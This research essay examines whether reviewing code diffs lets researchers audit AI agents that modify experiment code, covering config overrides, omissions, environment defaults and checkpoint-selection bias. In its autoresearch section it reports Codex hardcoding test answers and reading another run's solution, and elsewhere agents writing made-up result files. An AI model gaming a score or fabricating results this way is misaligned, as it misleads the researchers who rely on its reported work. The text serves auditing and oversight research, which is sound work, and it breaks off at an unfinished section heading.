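# Whether code diffs make AI agents' deviations from intended methods easier to audit

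## What a diff records, and the argument for auditing it

AI agents now run machine-learning experiments by changing existing research code. A researcher gives the agent working code and an instruction, for example to train the same model on twice as much text and report the test score. The agent edits some lines, runs the program and returns a number. Version-control software can then produce a diff, a list of the lines the agent added, removed or altered. A diff can be far shorter than the full program, so reading it seems like a quick way to check whether the agent did what the researcher asked.

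Audits need to take little effort because checking code is now slower than writing it. Barnes (2026), in *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research*, points out that agents write thousands of lines of working code in minutes, while a person may need days or weeks to become convinced that those lines are right. The worry here is agents that misread something, get careless or take a shortcut. An agent that deliberately hides what it did poses a different problem.

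### The repository and the agent

A research repository is the folder of files behind an experiment, usually with a history of earlier versions. The training code defines the model and adjusts it to fit the data. The data-loading code reads the dataset and applies the data split, which divides the data into parts for training, tuning and testing. An evaluation script turns the model's outputs into the reported score. A configuration file holds settings that the program reads when it starts, and the program uses a default for any value nobody has set. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS, in its *Code and Data Submission Guidelines*, asks authors to submit training code, evaluation code and a specification of dependencies (the outside software that the code needs). A reproducibility checklist hosted by McGill University adds the details of the data split and the exact command that produces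 each result.

That last item, the launch command, is easy to overlook. *train_shakespeare_char.py* is a 37-line configuration file for training a miniature language model on Shakespeare one character at a time. It sets the dataset, the batch size and how often the program tests the model. According to documentation for this code hosted by Mintlify, the training program begins with its own defaults, the configuration file overrides them, and anything the user types on the command line overrides both. Because of that last override, nobody can be sure what batch size a run used from the configuration file alone.

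An AI agent is a language model that reads files, edits code and runs commands in a loop to finish a task. The model itself only produces text. *How coding agents work*, by the programmer Simon Willison, explains that a surrounding program finds the tool calls in that text, such as terminal commands, runs them and puts the results into the next prompt. The full record of messages, commands and outputs is the agent's trajectory. It includes everything the agent tried and undid, whereas the diff shows only the code changes that remain at the end.

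Andrej Karpathy's *autoresearch* (2026) runs this loop in a deliberately tiny repository. The agent edits one file, `train.py`, trains a small language model for five minutes, checks whether its score on held-out text has improved, keeps or discards the edit, and starts again, completing about a hundred experiments a night. A second file, `prepare.py`, contains the data preparation and scoring code, which the agent is told not to edit. Karpathy says he limited the agent to one file partly to keep "diffs reviewable". A reviewer can then check what each experiment changed without rereading the full program a hundred times.

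*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes a similar practice on a larger project. Each hypothesis the agent accepted has its own commit, or saved snapshot, with a message in a fixed format that names the hypothesis, so the project's history also serves as an audit trail.

### Reading a diff

The starting code, B, is the repository before the agent changes it, and Δ is the diff. GNU, the free-software project behind a widely used diff program, describes diff in its manual as subtracting one file from another. Adding the difference to the original file reproduces the changed file, so B plus Δ gives the agent's final code. The unchanged code is everything in B that Δ does not change.

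Here is an invented edit to the Shakespeare configuration file:

```
@@ -17,3 +17,3 @@
 gradient_accumulation_steps = 1
-batch_size = 64
+batch_size = 32
 block_size = 256 # context of up to 256 previous characters
```

This diff covers three lines, starting at line 17 in both the old and new files. The batch size changes from 64 to 32, while the line before it, which sets the accumulation steps to 1, and the line after it, about block size, stay the same. A minus sign marks a removed line, a plus sign an added one and a space an unchanged one. The unchanged lines provide context. There are usually three on each side of a change, according to GNU's *Unified Format*, but this example has one.

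The diff alone doesn't show whether the agent did the right thing. The batch size is the number of examples the program processes at once, and the accumulation setting is the number of batches it processes before each update to the model. Their product, the number of examples behind each update, has fallen from 64 to 32. If the researcher asked for smaller updates, the edit is correct. But if the researcher asked the agent to make the program fit on a smaller graphics card without otherwise changing the training, the agent should also have raised the accumulation setting to 2. Not doing so is an omission, a failure to change code that the method required changing. The diff is identical in both cases, and it shows the accumulation setting only because that line is next to the edited one. If the launch command contained `--batch_size=64`, the edit had no effect on the run.

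### What an audit has to establish

The intended method is the experimental procedure that the researcher asked for, as stated in the instruction and any paper it refers to. A deviation is any difference between that procedure and the one that ran, whatever the cause. An audit examines whether the two match. Two principles from NASA's *Basics of Software Auditing* apply well here: auditors should settle the criteria before the project starts, and they should draw conclusions only from the evidence collected. For an experiment, the intended method supplies the criteria, so an auditor needs a clear statement of it to compare with the diff.

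This is a different question from whether the code runs. When a program finishes without an error it returns exit code 0, and plenty of wrong experiments do that. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Execution*, list four things that a faithful reproduction of a paper needs:

- The code contains the method that the paper describes.
- The data, preprocessing, training and baselines (the methods it is compared with) stay relevant to the original experiment.
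- The experiment can test the central claim with the computing power available.
- The results are valid evidence for or against that claim.

A program can return exit code 0, print a believable score and still fail on all four counts. In one of their examples of a silent deviation, an agent runs out of memory and shrinks the input images from 256 by 256 pixels to 64 by 64. The program then finishes, and the researcher gets a plausible number from a different experiment. Whole repositories can have the same problem, and *Beyond the Text* (2026) warns that running the code may not expose it.

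An audit compares a run with its instructions and does not judge whether the code is well written. Tidy, well-tested code can still train on the wrong part of the data. Some of what Yu and colleagues require also goes beyond this comparison. If the researcher specified an experiment too small to test the claim, an agent could follow the method perfectly and still produce an uninformative result.

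### The argument in three premises

The case for auditing by diff rests on three premises:

1. Everything the agent changed in the procedure is in the diff, and the diff is small.
2. A reviewer who reads the diff notices departures from the intended method.
3. The unchanged code, the software environment and the launch command already carry out the rest of the method.

Premise 1 is nearly true by construction for the files that version control tracks. Git's *Recording Changes to the Repository* divides the files in a working folder into tracked and untracked ones, and an ordinary diff covers the tracked ones. Debian's *gitignore* manual page describes how users list files for Git to ignore. These lists often include large datasets and saved models, so an agent could regenerate a data file without adding a line to the diff. A diff of the final code can also miss problems caused by the order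 in which steps were run. Barnes imagines an agent that quietly modifies the script for step 2 after step 8 has used its output. The step 8 result would then be out of date, but the diff would not show this.

An agent makes the diff longer when it over-edits, meaning it changes code that the instruction did not ask it to change. Even a short diff can make a large change to the experiment. In Karpathy's repository, the setting `DEPTH` controls the model's complexity and many other variables are functions of it, so editing that one number changes much of the model.

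Premise 2 is about the reviewer, whose performance can be measured by recall, the share of known problems the reviewer finds, and precision, the share of the reviewer's reports that are correct. For the argument to hold, recall must be high. Precision must also be tolerable, because ten false alarms for each real deviation would use up the time that the short diff was supposed to save.

The argument depends most on premise 3, which people rarely state. It is often reasonable to believe, because other people have usually run the starting code before the agent arrives. If that code still reproduces a known score, its data loading and scoring probably work correctly for the experiment it was written for. Autoresearch nearly guarantees the premise because the task is to improve a score that a fixed file computes, so the unchanged scoring code is part of the method by definition.

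Even there, the diff leaves out part of the procedure. The number of tokens (the pieces of text the model works on) in each training pass is the product of a setting in `train.py` and another in `prepare.py`, so an edit to `train.py` can show only one of them. The hardware also matters, because a faster machine does more training within the five-minute limit. Karpathy accepts that results from different machines are not comparable.

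The run records in *LoopTitan* (2026), a project in which researchers and agents worked together, suggest what else an auditor might want. Each record specifies the commit, the state of the working files, and the resolved configuration, meaning the settings left after every override has been applied. It also includes hashes of the software environment and the data, which are short fingerprints that change when the content does. An auditor who has the starting code can use a diff to recover the code, but not the resolved configuration or the hashes.

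### Easier and enough

People often conflate two conclusions drawn from these premises. The first is that an audit is easier when the agent edits existing code than when it writes a program from scratch. The second is that reading the diff is enough for an audit. The first can be true even if the second is false, because an audit can become easier and still require more than the diff.

Let *a* be the share of deviations that show in the diff, and let *r* be the share of those that the reviewer catches. Reading the diff then finds *a* × *r* of all deviations, and it is sufficient only if *a* × *r* is close to 1. For a program written from scratch, the whole program is the diff, so *a* is close to 1. But there is more code to read, so a reviewer with the same few hours will catch a smaller share than *r*, say *s*. To conclude that an agent's deviations are easier to find in a diff against starting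 code than in a program written from scratch, *a* × *r* only has to be larger than *s*.

As a hypothetical example, if 60% of deviations show in the diff and the reviewer catches 70% of those, the audit finds 42% of all deviations. A reviewer who would have found 25% in a long new program does better with the diff, but still misses more than half. If only 30% of deviations show in the diff, the same reviewer finds 21%, which is worse than with the new program. Working from existing code gives the reviewer less to read but also leaves part of the procedure out of the diff, and which effect is larger is an empirical question.

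These shares do not reflect that existing code, such as a working data loader and evaluation script, gives the agent fewer chances to make mistakes, so there may be fewer deviations to find. This supports the comparative conclusion but does little for sufficiency, because a researcher relying on one particular result needs to know whether that result is sound, and a lower average number of mistakes does not show this.

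The main counter-argument is against premise 3. To extend a repository correctly, an agent has to understand the parts it leaves alone, and agents misread defaults, configuration files, data splits and evaluation scripts. An agent that wrongly believes the evaluation script already uses the test data will see no reason to edit it. The deviation is then in code that the diff never touches, and the diff looks short and clean. This sort of mistake is easy to make in research code. *AutoSOTA* (2026) describes repositories with undocumented assumptions about the environment, and with evaluation commands that a reader has to piece together from the README, the paper and scattered comments. The problem may be worse in unusual code. In October 2025 Karpathy complained that models "kept misunderstanding the code" of his nanochat project because they expected the typical ways of doing things (quoted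 in Willison, 2025). Models have improved a great deal since then, so the remark is weak evidence about current agents, but it is relevant to autoresearch, whose training code is a simplified version of nanochat. The objection also somewhat weakens premise 2, since a reviewer who has not read the unchanged code may make the same wrong assumption as the agent and approve the diff.

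## Where a deviation can sit relative to the diff

The code is only part of what determines an experiment's result. A formula makes the other parts explicit:

Result = Run(B ⊕ Δ, E, c)

The symbol ⊕ means applying the diff Δ to the starting code B. E is the environment, such as the installed library versions and cached data, and c is the launch command. Reproducible Builds, a project that helps people check that a program comes from its published source, uses the same three inputs in its *Definitions*. It calls a build reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and build instructions can recreate its output bit for bit. Training a model often falls short of that standard because random numbers and parallel arithmetic can shift the score slightly between runs, but the same three inputs apply.

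### Four places

A deviation can come from the code, from E or from c. If it comes from the code, the agent either changed a relevant line or left alone something that needed changing. A changed line can be wrong on its face, or wrong only because of code somewhere else. That gives four places for a deviation:

1. A changed line that contradicts the instruction.
2. A changed line that looks right but is wrong given code elsewhere in the repository.
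3. Unchanged code that the agent should have changed, which is an omission.
4. The environment or the launch command, outside the repository.

The order reflects how much a reviewer needs besides the diff. To catch a line that contradicts the instruction, the reviewer needs only the instruction. To catch a line that other code defeats, the reviewer has to find that other code, but the diff gives a name to search for. For an omission, the diff doesn't give one. A reviewer who read every line of the final code could still miss a problem in E or c.

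The middle two differ in whether the agent added a line to meet the requirement. If it did, the deviation counts as a changed line that looks right, because the reviewer sees an apparent success. If no line addresses the requirement, the deviation is an omission. This boundary can look arbitrary when another file overrides the setting that the agent edited, since one could also say that the agent omitted to edit the other file.

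### One instruction, one diff

Suppose a researcher asks an agent to add label smoothing of 0.1 to a program that trains an image classifier, train for 50 epochs without early stopping, and report the final-epoch test accuracy. An epoch is one pass through the training data. Early stopping ends training once the score on held-out data stops improving.

*Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015) introduced label smoothing, which makes training targets less absolute by mixing the correct label with a distribution spread over all the labels. With ten classes, an even spread and smoothing of 0.1, the target for the correct class falls from 1 to 0.91 and each of the others rises from 0 to 0.01. In PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, label smoothing is one argument of the loss function and defaults to 0.0, meaning no smoothing.

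The agent returns this diff:

```
--- a/config.yaml
+++ b/config.yaml
@@ -6,3 +6,3 @@
 batch_size: 64
-epochs: 30
+epochs: 50
 learning_rate: 0.1
--- a/train.py
+++ b/train.py
@@ -48,3 +48,3 @@
 model = build_model(cfg)
-loss_fn = nn.CrossEntropyLoss()
+loss_fn = nn.CrossEntropyLoss(label_smoothing=0.01)
 optimizer = build_optimizer(model, cfg)
```

It contains or conceals four deviations, one in each place.

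The researcher asked for a label smoothing value of 0.1 and the agent mistyped it as 0.01, so the target for the correct class is 0.991 and the model trains with almost no smoothing. A reviewer who has the instruction can find this error from the diff alone, but might still miss it because 0.01 is an ordinary value.

The line `epochs: 50` in `config.yaml` is exactly what the researcher asked for, but the program then loads a settings file for the dataset that contains `epochs: 30`, so the model trains for 30 epochs. The agent had little reason to suspect this, because both files originally had the same value and the old logs showed it too. Hydra, a tool that assembles a program's settings from several files, works this way. According to Hydra's *The Defaults List*, when several files define the same value, Hydra uses the value from the last one loaded. A reviewer of the diff sees a correct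 line and will probably approve it. In that respect the diff is worse than uninformative, because it is evidence for a 50-epoch run that did not happen.

A function in `train.py` enables early stopping by default, and the agent never turned it off. `evaluate.py` scores a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) on the test set every five epochs and reports the highest score, but the researcher wanted the last one. Neither the early stopping default nor the scoring code appears in the diff.

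A careful reviewer could go through the instruction's four requirements one at a time and find that the diff has lines for only two. The same diff would be complete if the starting code already had early stopping off and already reported the final epoch, so the diff alone can't show whether the other two requirements were missed. This check also depends on an explicit instruction. Had the researcher written "train as in the paper", someone would first have had to extract the list of requirements from the paper.

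The training code resizes each photograph with a library function and doesn't specify the resizing method, so the function uses its default. The agent's machine has a newer version of the library, whose default differs from the one used in the researcher's earlier runs. Reading the whole repository would not reveal this unless a file recorded the library version. The launch command can also introduce a deviation that the repository doesn't show. If the agent ran the program with `epochs=2` to check that it worked, and then reported the score from that trial, the result could be worthless even if the code had no errors.

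Of these four deviations, only the mistyped value clearly counts towards *a*, the share that shows in the diff. The omission and the library default don't. The overridden epochs are debatable, because the diff shows the relevant line but not that it's wrong. Anyone who estimates *a* therefore has to decide whether to count such lines. Counting them will lower *r*, because reviewers will approve many of them.

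### How ordinary these places are

Software engineers ran into the same limits when they tried to trace bugs back to the changes that caused them. The standard method, SZZ, takes the lines that a bug fix deleted and looks up which earlier commit last touched them. This doesn't work when the fix only adds lines, because there are no deleted lines to trace.

*Evaluating SZZ Implementations* (Lyu, Kang and colleagues, 2023) covers more than 76,000 pairs of Linux kernel commits, each made up of a bug fix and the commit that its developer labelled as the cause. More than 13% of the commits that caused a bug share no file with the commit that fixed it. In one case, a developer changed a constant used in several files, each of which then needed a unit conversion, and missed one of them. To notice the problem from the diff, a reviewer would have had to know where else the kernel used that constant.

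In the same data, 17.65% of the fixes only add lines. Among the security fixes in *TraceVIC* (2026), the share was 24.2% (183 of 755). Both figures are weaker evidence about omissions than the 13% figure. A fix that only adds lines suggests that something was missing, but it may have been missing from code that the faulty commit had just added, where a reviewer could have noticed the gap. The 13% figure describes people working on an operating system, so it can show that such deviations are common in code, but not how often agents that run experiments make them.

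The equivalent of a problem in E is a kind of extrinsic bug. *Watch out for Extrinsic Bugs!* (2021) distinguishes intrinsic bugs, which come from recorded changes to the code, from extrinsic bugs, which come from outside factors such as a change in another program's interface. *SZZ in the time of Pull Requests* (2022) cites a finding that 15% of bugs are extrinsic. These also include bugs caused by changes in users' requirements, so the share that comes from the environment is probably lower.

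Changes to a library's defaults can have very large effects on a program's results. In *Unboxing Default Argument Breaking Changes in 1 + 2 Data Science Libraries*, Montandon, Silva and colleagues (2024) wrote a 21-line script that sorts newsgroup posts by topic, using a scikit-learn classifier with nearly all its settings at their defaults. The script's accuracy was 5% under version 0.21 of the library and 82% under version 0.22, because the maintainers had changed the default formula for one setting. The study found 93 changed defaults across three popular Python libraries. About 35% of the programs that use scikit-learn relied on at least one of them, against 21% for pandas and about 0.1% for NumPy. The results of these programs could change, though most changes will be much milder than the one in the script.

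A changed default rarely produces an error message that would reveal the problem. *Who Broke Me?* (2026) describes a chat-bot plugin that requested three random items from a library. After an upgrade, the call still ran, but the library ignored the number and returned one item. The plugin's tests caught the fault. *Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems* (2026) points out that tests reveal this kind of fault only if they exercise the affected behaviour.

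A change in Hydra shows how a deviation can sit in both a settings file and the library version. Hydra's *Changes to default composition order* gives an example in which a main settings file sets `x: 10` and loads a second file that sets `x: 20`. Version 1.0 produces 20 and version 1.1 produces 10, because in the newer version the main file overrides the second. If the image classifier used Hydra and arranged its settings the same way, `epochs: 50` in the main file would have no effect under 1.0 but would work under 1.1. A reviewer would then need both the second file and the version number to know how long the model trained. Version 1.1 prints a warning about the new order, but the warning would appear in the run's output, not in the diff.

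### What the omission costs

The best-checkpoint omission is worth working out, because its size is easy to calculate and it produces an entirely believable score. Suppose the test set has 1,600 items and the model's true accuracy, meaning the share it would get right on an unlimited supply of similar images, is 80% at every checkpoint. The standard error, which is the typical gap between a measured accuracy and the true one, is

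√(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,600) = 0.01, or 1 percentage point.

A 50-epoch run with a checkpoint every five epochs has ten checkpoints. If the errors in their scores are independent and roughly follow a bell curve, the highest of the ten scores averages 1.54 standard errors above the true accuracy. The script then reports about 81.5% for a model whose true accuracy is 80%.

The errors will not really be independent. All ten checkpoints classify the same 1,600 images, and each checkpoint is a slightly altered version of the one before it, so an image that fools one will often fool the next. Let ρ be the correlation between the errors of any two checkpoints. The part of the error that all ten share moves every score up or down together, so it gives no checkpoint an advantage over the others. Only the remainder does, and the expected gain becomes 1.54 × √(1 − ρ) points. Average gains in percentage points,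 for three numbers of checkpoints, are:

| Checkpoints | Independent errors | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| 20 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 0.8 |

Assuming that every checkpoint is equally good also tends to exaggerate the gain. Checkpoints from early in training are usually worse, so fewer than ten have a realistic chance of scoring highest.

Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, measured the effect on real language models. They took 75 completed training runs, most with 10 or 11 checkpoints, and repeatedly split the test questions into halves. Each time, they chose the checkpoint with the best accuracy on one half and compared it with the final checkpoint on both halves. The chosen checkpoint was ahead by 1.33 points on the half used to choose it, but by only 0.05 points on the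 other half, which is indistinguishable from zero, so nearly all of the apparent advantage was luck. The most common test in the study had about 660 questions in each half. With that many questions, choosing the best of ten checkpoints that all have a true accuracy of 80% and independent measurement errors would give an apparent gain of about 2.4 points. The smaller gain they found is what we would expect if the errors were correlated, although the study combines tests of several sizes.

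The gain can be much larger with a smaller test set and more candidates. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) considers 50 models, each with a true accuracy of 86%, tested on 200 items. If their errors are independent, the highest score will average 91.2%.

A point and a half is a lot in this experiment. *Rethinking the Inception Architecture* introduced label smoothing and reported an improvement of about 0.2 points on the ImageNet image-recognition benchmark. Even with a correlation of 0.8, the omission adds more than three times that.

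The usual safeguard is to choose the checkpoint on a separate validation set. *How to avoid machine learning pitfalls* (2021) explains that a test set used for such choices becomes an implicit part of training and no longer gives an independent measure. But *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (2020) found that most papers in one area of image recognition had no validation set, checked test accuracy at intervals during training, and reported the best value. An agent that builds on code from such a paper inherits the problem.

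### When the comparison run cancels the error

To find out whether label smoothing helps, the researcher also needs a run without it. Suppose smoothing really adds 0.2 points, from 80.0% to 80.2%. If both runs use the same script, the same test set and ten checkpoints, the script reports about 81.5% and 81.7% on average. Both scores are too high, but the difference is right. The agent has still deviated from the method, because the researcher asked for final-epoch accuracy, and anyone who quotes the 81.7% will be wrong. The conclusion about label smoothing survives. (A single pair of runs on 1,600 items couldn't reliably detect 0.2 points anyway, but that is a weakness in the researcher's design and not a deviation by the agent.)

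The errors don't cancel if the comparison score comes from somewhere else. If the researcher compares the agent's 81.7% with an old final-epoch score of 80.0%, smoothing appears to add 1.7 points, more than eight times its real effect.

The gains can also fail to cancel when both runs use the same code. Early stopping is still on, so it could end the comparison run after 25 epochs but let the smoothed run finish. The comparison run would then have five checkpoints and gain about 1.2 points, while the smoothed run would gain 1.5. This would give smoothing a spurious advantage of nearly 0.4 points, about twice its real effect. A spurious difference also arises if smoothing changes how much the scores vary between checkpoints. If the correlation between checkpoints is 0.8 in the comparison run and 0.5 in the smoothed run, the gains are 0.7 and 1.1 points.

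The harm from an omission can depend on the history of a different run. A reviewer who has found the best-checkpoint code still needs information that isn't in the diff: where the comparison score came from, how many checkpoints each run had, and ideally the score of every checkpoint.

### Hard cases

A deviation can sit in a new file that duplicates old code. Suppose the agent leaves `train.py` unchanged, copies its 400 lines into `train_smooth.py` and edits one line of the copy. The diff then shows all 400 lines as added, including the early-stopping default that the agent failed to change. The reviewer can now see that omission, but the diff is no longer short.

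Git can detect copies and show only how a copy differs from its original. Its ordinary copy detection looks for originals only among files that the agent modified or deleted, so here the reviewer would need `--find-copies-harder`, which also searches unmodified files. The diff then shrinks to the one edited line and again omits the early-stopping default. Where a deviation sits relative to the diff therefore depends on how the diff is computed, even when the experiment is the same, and a reviewer who chooses the shorter version lowers *a* to raise *r*. The launch command also matters more after duplication, because the repository now has two training programs and the diff doesn't show which one the agent ran.

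**A fallback that hides a failed call.** Suppose the agent gets the smoothing value right but adds a precaution:

```
+try:
+    loss_fn = nn.CrossEntropyLoss(label_smoothing=0.1)
+except TypeError:
+    loss_fn = nn.CrossEntropyLoss()
```

If the installed version of PyTorch doesn't have this argument, the first call fails, the program switches to the ordinary loss, and training finishes normally with no smoothing. The diff shows that this could happen, but whether it did depends on E. With a recent version, the first call succeeds and there is no deviation. The deviation therefore sits in the environment, even though the agent's own lines made it possible and hid it. A reviewer can reasonably object to those lines without knowing the version, since a run without smoothing is useless to this researcher and a crash would have been more informative.

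The reviewer has much less evidence when the fallback is already in the starting code. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), which catalogues silent failures in a working agent system, describes a summary function that counted only the checks marked as failed. Crashed checks were marked differently and left out of the count, so the program reported that everything was in order. An agent could add a correct new check to such a system, and a reviewer could approve it, without either learning that the check crashed every time. Sometimes the agent itself acts as the fallback. In the small samples of *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026), coding agents without access to their data sometimes wrote a made-up result file.

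Many programs for forecasting time series descend from the code of Informer, a 2021 model. That code passes the test data to the model in batches and discards the last batch if it isn't full, so the test set depends on the batch size. With 1,600 test items, the program scores all of them in batches of 64 but drops 64 of them in batches of 256. *SparseTSF* (2024), whose authors had inherited the bug and published corrected results, reports that large batches made scores on two of the standard datasets look significantly better, with fairly minor effects elsewhere.

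Ait Yahia, El Mahdaouy and Berrada (2026), in *How Many Parameters Does Forecasting Need?*, examined sixteen official repositories. Five still drop the last batch by default, not counting an older one that predates the bug report. One of the five, xPatch, keeps the behaviour so that its scores match published ones, and its documentation points readers to separate results without it.

Whether an agent deviates by extending one of these repositories and leaving the bug in depends on what the researcher asked for. If the instruction is to follow the paper, and the paper describes a score on the whole test set, leaving the bug in is an omission, even though the paper's own results came from the same code. But if the researcher asked for a score comparable with the published table, the agent has to match the procedure that produced the table, including the bug. An agent that corrected the loader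 without saying so would then be deviating, and its score, though a better measurement, would be less comparable with the published ones.

The diff is misleading whether the agent leaves the bug in or fixes it. If the bug stays, the diff has no line to review. If the agent fixes it, the diff shows a one-line change from `drop_last=True` to `drop_last=False` that nobody asked for, and a reviewer who doesn't know about the bug could easily mistake the fix for over-editing and revert it.

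## Whether an agent's changes stay small and confined

Premise 1 requires the diff to contain everything the agent changed and to be short enough to read. Karpathy's autoresearch nearly guarantees both, because the agent may edit only `train.py`, a file of about 630 lines that contains the model, the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the model to fit the data) and the training loop. Most research code is less tidy, so autoresearch is a favourable case for this premise.

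### What one editable file rules out

The data preparation and scoring code in `prepare.py` stays fixed so that experiments remain comparable, according to the *karpathy/autoresearch Reference Guide* (2026). The score is the number of bits the model needs for each byte of held-out text, so lower is better. An agent would have to edit `prepare.py` to change the held-out text or the scoring method. A reviewer could spot that edit in the list of changed files without reading any code. Only an instruction keeps the agent from editing the file, so the check is worth making every time.

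The agent can still make mistakes inside `train.py`. That file calls the data loader and the scoring function, so a careless edit could request the wrong part of the data or let training run past the five-minute limit, though mistakes like these at least appear in the diff.

Some changes are clear in the diff but still misleading. In one run of 83 experiments, the agent kept 15 changes, the last of which replaced the random seed 42 with 137. The seed determines the random numbers that training starts from, so a better score from a new seed is luck. A reviewer can see the new seed in the diff, but one who looked only at the score would count the change as progress.

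Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026), in *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, saw a more serious shortcut. They gave two agents, Claude Code and OpenAI Codex, one editable file and a fixed scoring script. The task was to identify which verses of the Quran appear in a noisy speech transcript, and each agent had three runs. In every run, Codex wrote the answers to individual test items into the program, between 19 and 41 verse numbers each time. Claude Code memorized no answers, and Codex's average error was about a tenth of Claude Code's. The instructions didn't forbid memorizing answers, but doing so plainly defeated the purpose of the task.

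The diff made memorized verse numbers easy to find, because each was a six-digit constant in the one file the agent could edit. The researchers counted them with a short script. Another Codex shortcut was harder to recognize. The program merged two verses whenever certain words were missing. This looks like a general rule but fits only one recording, and a reviewer would need the data to notice. The researchers then held back part of the data, stopped the error report from printing correct answers, told both agents about the hidden part, and isolated the runs from each other. After that, neither agent's programs contained memorized verse numbers, but the researchers made all four changes at once, so the effect of each is unknown.

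The isolation was necessary because in one run, Codex had read another run's unfinished solution through the shared version history. The researchers discarded that run. Its diff would have shown the code but not where Codex got it.

### How long a night's diffs take to read

Autoresearch completes about 12 experiments an hour, or 100 a night. If a reviewer spends five minutes on each diff, reading a night's work takes eight hours and 20 minutes. Each experiment also trains for five minutes, so one person reading without a break could only just keep up with one graphics card. The reading time is an assumption, since a new learning rate takes seconds to read and a new kind of attention layer could take an hour.

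A reviewer who reads only the changes that the loop kept has much less to read. For the run with 83 experiments, this cuts the reading time from about seven hours to 75 minutes. Kahn (2026), in *‘The Karpathy Loop’*, describes a longer run in which the agent did 700 experiments in two days and found 20 useful changes. At the same rate, reading all 700 diffs would take 58 hours, longer than the run itself, but reading 20 would take 100 minutes.

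Skipping the rejected changes is reasonable if the researcher only cares about the final model, but riskier if they also want to learn which ideas don't work. When an agent implements a good idea wrongly and gets a bad score, the loop discards the change and nobody reads the diff that would have shown the mistake. The number of failed attempts also matters for interpreting the successes, for the same reason that the best of ten checkpoints looks better than it is.

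A reviewer could also read a single diff between the original `train.py` and the final one. This would never take very long with a 630-line file, but the diff wouldn't show which change produced which gain. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research* avoids that problem by testing one hypothesis at a time, and it doesn't run experiments in parallel because that would make the effect of each change harder to isolate. Kahn reports that Karpathy, by contrast, wants many agents working on the code at once, and that the training code at leading AI companies is orders of magnitude larger than 630 lines.

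### How small changes add up

Each experiment's diff compares the code only with the previous version, so a reviewer may not notice how far the code has moved from where it started. Garry's List's *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab* reproduces the list of changes kept from the 83-experiment run. Three of them affect how much earlier text the model's layers can use. The agent increased the share of layers that use a short window, then cut that window from half of the available text to a quarter, and later to an eighth, or 256 tokens. Each change was modest and improved the score, but together they left most layers with a window only a quarter as long as the original short window.

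Autoresearch allows this, so it isn't a deviation there. But suppose a researcher wanted a model for long documents and mentioned that only in passing. A reviewer who had already approved the previous cut to the window might well approve the next one, from a quarter to an eighth. The diff between the first and last versions would make the problem much easier to see.

The best evidence on longer runs comes from He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Diff*. They ran loops like autoresearch for hundreds of iterations on four tasks: training a small language model, teaching a model to follow instructions, training one on arithmetic word problems, and improving a prompt. They compared the text of the 20 most recently accepted diffs and found that its variety barely changed over the run. But when they sorted the edits by purpose, such as changing the learning rate or the model's structure,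 the variety shrank. On the instruction task, it fell between iterations 30 and 300 by the equivalent of going from about six equally common kinds of edit to about three. Someone reading the diffs would have seen different lines change each time while the agent kept trying the same few things.

The gains also became less trustworthy. By iteration 300, the score the agent was optimizing had improved 2.0 to 2.6 times as much as scores on separate tests. For the small language model, the loss (a measure of prediction error) fell by 0.142 on the loop's own validation text and by 0.058 on other text.

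Part of that gap is to be expected, because the separate tests used different material and even a real improvement rarely carries over in full. As a control, He and colleagues also ran a version that picked edits at random from a collection the agent had produced at the start, without learning from results. Its loss fell by only 0.073 on the loop's validation text, but 78% of that reduction (0.057) carried over to the separate test. Hundreds of rounds of feedback therefore nearly doubled the apparent gain but added almost nothing on other text. On the remaining three tasks, the full loop beat random picking by less than one percentage point on the separate tests.

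Those results come from small models and three to five runs per task, and drift isn't always this bad. Kahn reports that training time fell by 11% when Karpathy applied the 20 changes from his two-day run to a larger model, so at least some of the gains were real. But adlrocha reports in *Auto-research* that some gains from one session failed to reappear in the next, and that Karpathy acknowledged the risk of overfitting to the validation set.

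A reviewer auditing one diff at a time could correctly judge every accepted diff harmless and still approve a result that is mostly overfitting. He and colleagues found the overfitting by running other tests, and reviewing the individual diffs more carefully would not have replaced those tests.

### The size of agents' changes in ordinary software

Most of the data on the size of agents' changes comes from general software projects. Agents propose changes to these projects through pull requests, which maintainers review before merging. Li, Zhang and Hassan (2026), in *AIDev*, collected 932,791 pull requests from five agents, and most research on this question uses their dataset.

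The typical change is small. Pham and Ghaleb (2026), in *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, analyzed 31,268 closed pull requests by agents and 6,135 by people:

| Median per pull request | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | 90 | 88 |
| Files changed | 3 | 4 |
| Directories changed | 1 | 2 |

In *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code*, Ogenrwot and Businge (2026) also found that agents' merged pull requests touch fewer files than people's. The pattern varies by agent, and the studies differ on Devin. Ogenrwot and Businge found that it makes narrow changes. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026) looked only at Python projects and found that Devin and Claude Code touch more files than people do, while Copilot and Cursor touch fewer.

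A median does not show how large the biggest changes are. The 19,881 merged pull requests in *Documentation Drift in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) contain 177,743 changes to code files, an average of about nine each. If the median there is also about three, the larger half of the pull requests must average around 15 files or more. An auditor reading diffs would get through most reviews quickly but occasionally face a very long one.

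These figures are only a rough guide to research code. People choose which tasks to give to agents, and nearly a fifth of the agents' pull requests in Pham and Ghaleb's data are for documentation or tests. The pull requests also date from December 2024 to July 2025, and agents have since taken on much longer tasks, so their changes may now be larger.

A change to a few files can also depend on many others. In *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, Farrag (2026) examined 92,042 comments that human reviewers left on agents' pull requests and found that 6.5% named existing code outside the change. In one example, an agent had documented a function that evaluates data, and the reviewer recommended a different version of the function, defined in a file the agent hadn't touched. The true share is probably higher, because Farrag counted only comments that name a file or a piece of code in a recognizable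 way. The odds of such a comment rose by 35% for each tenfold increase in the number of code files. People's pull requests showed a similar pattern, so it seems to come from working in a large repository rather than from a weakness specific to agents.

### Whether the agent's description can replace the diff

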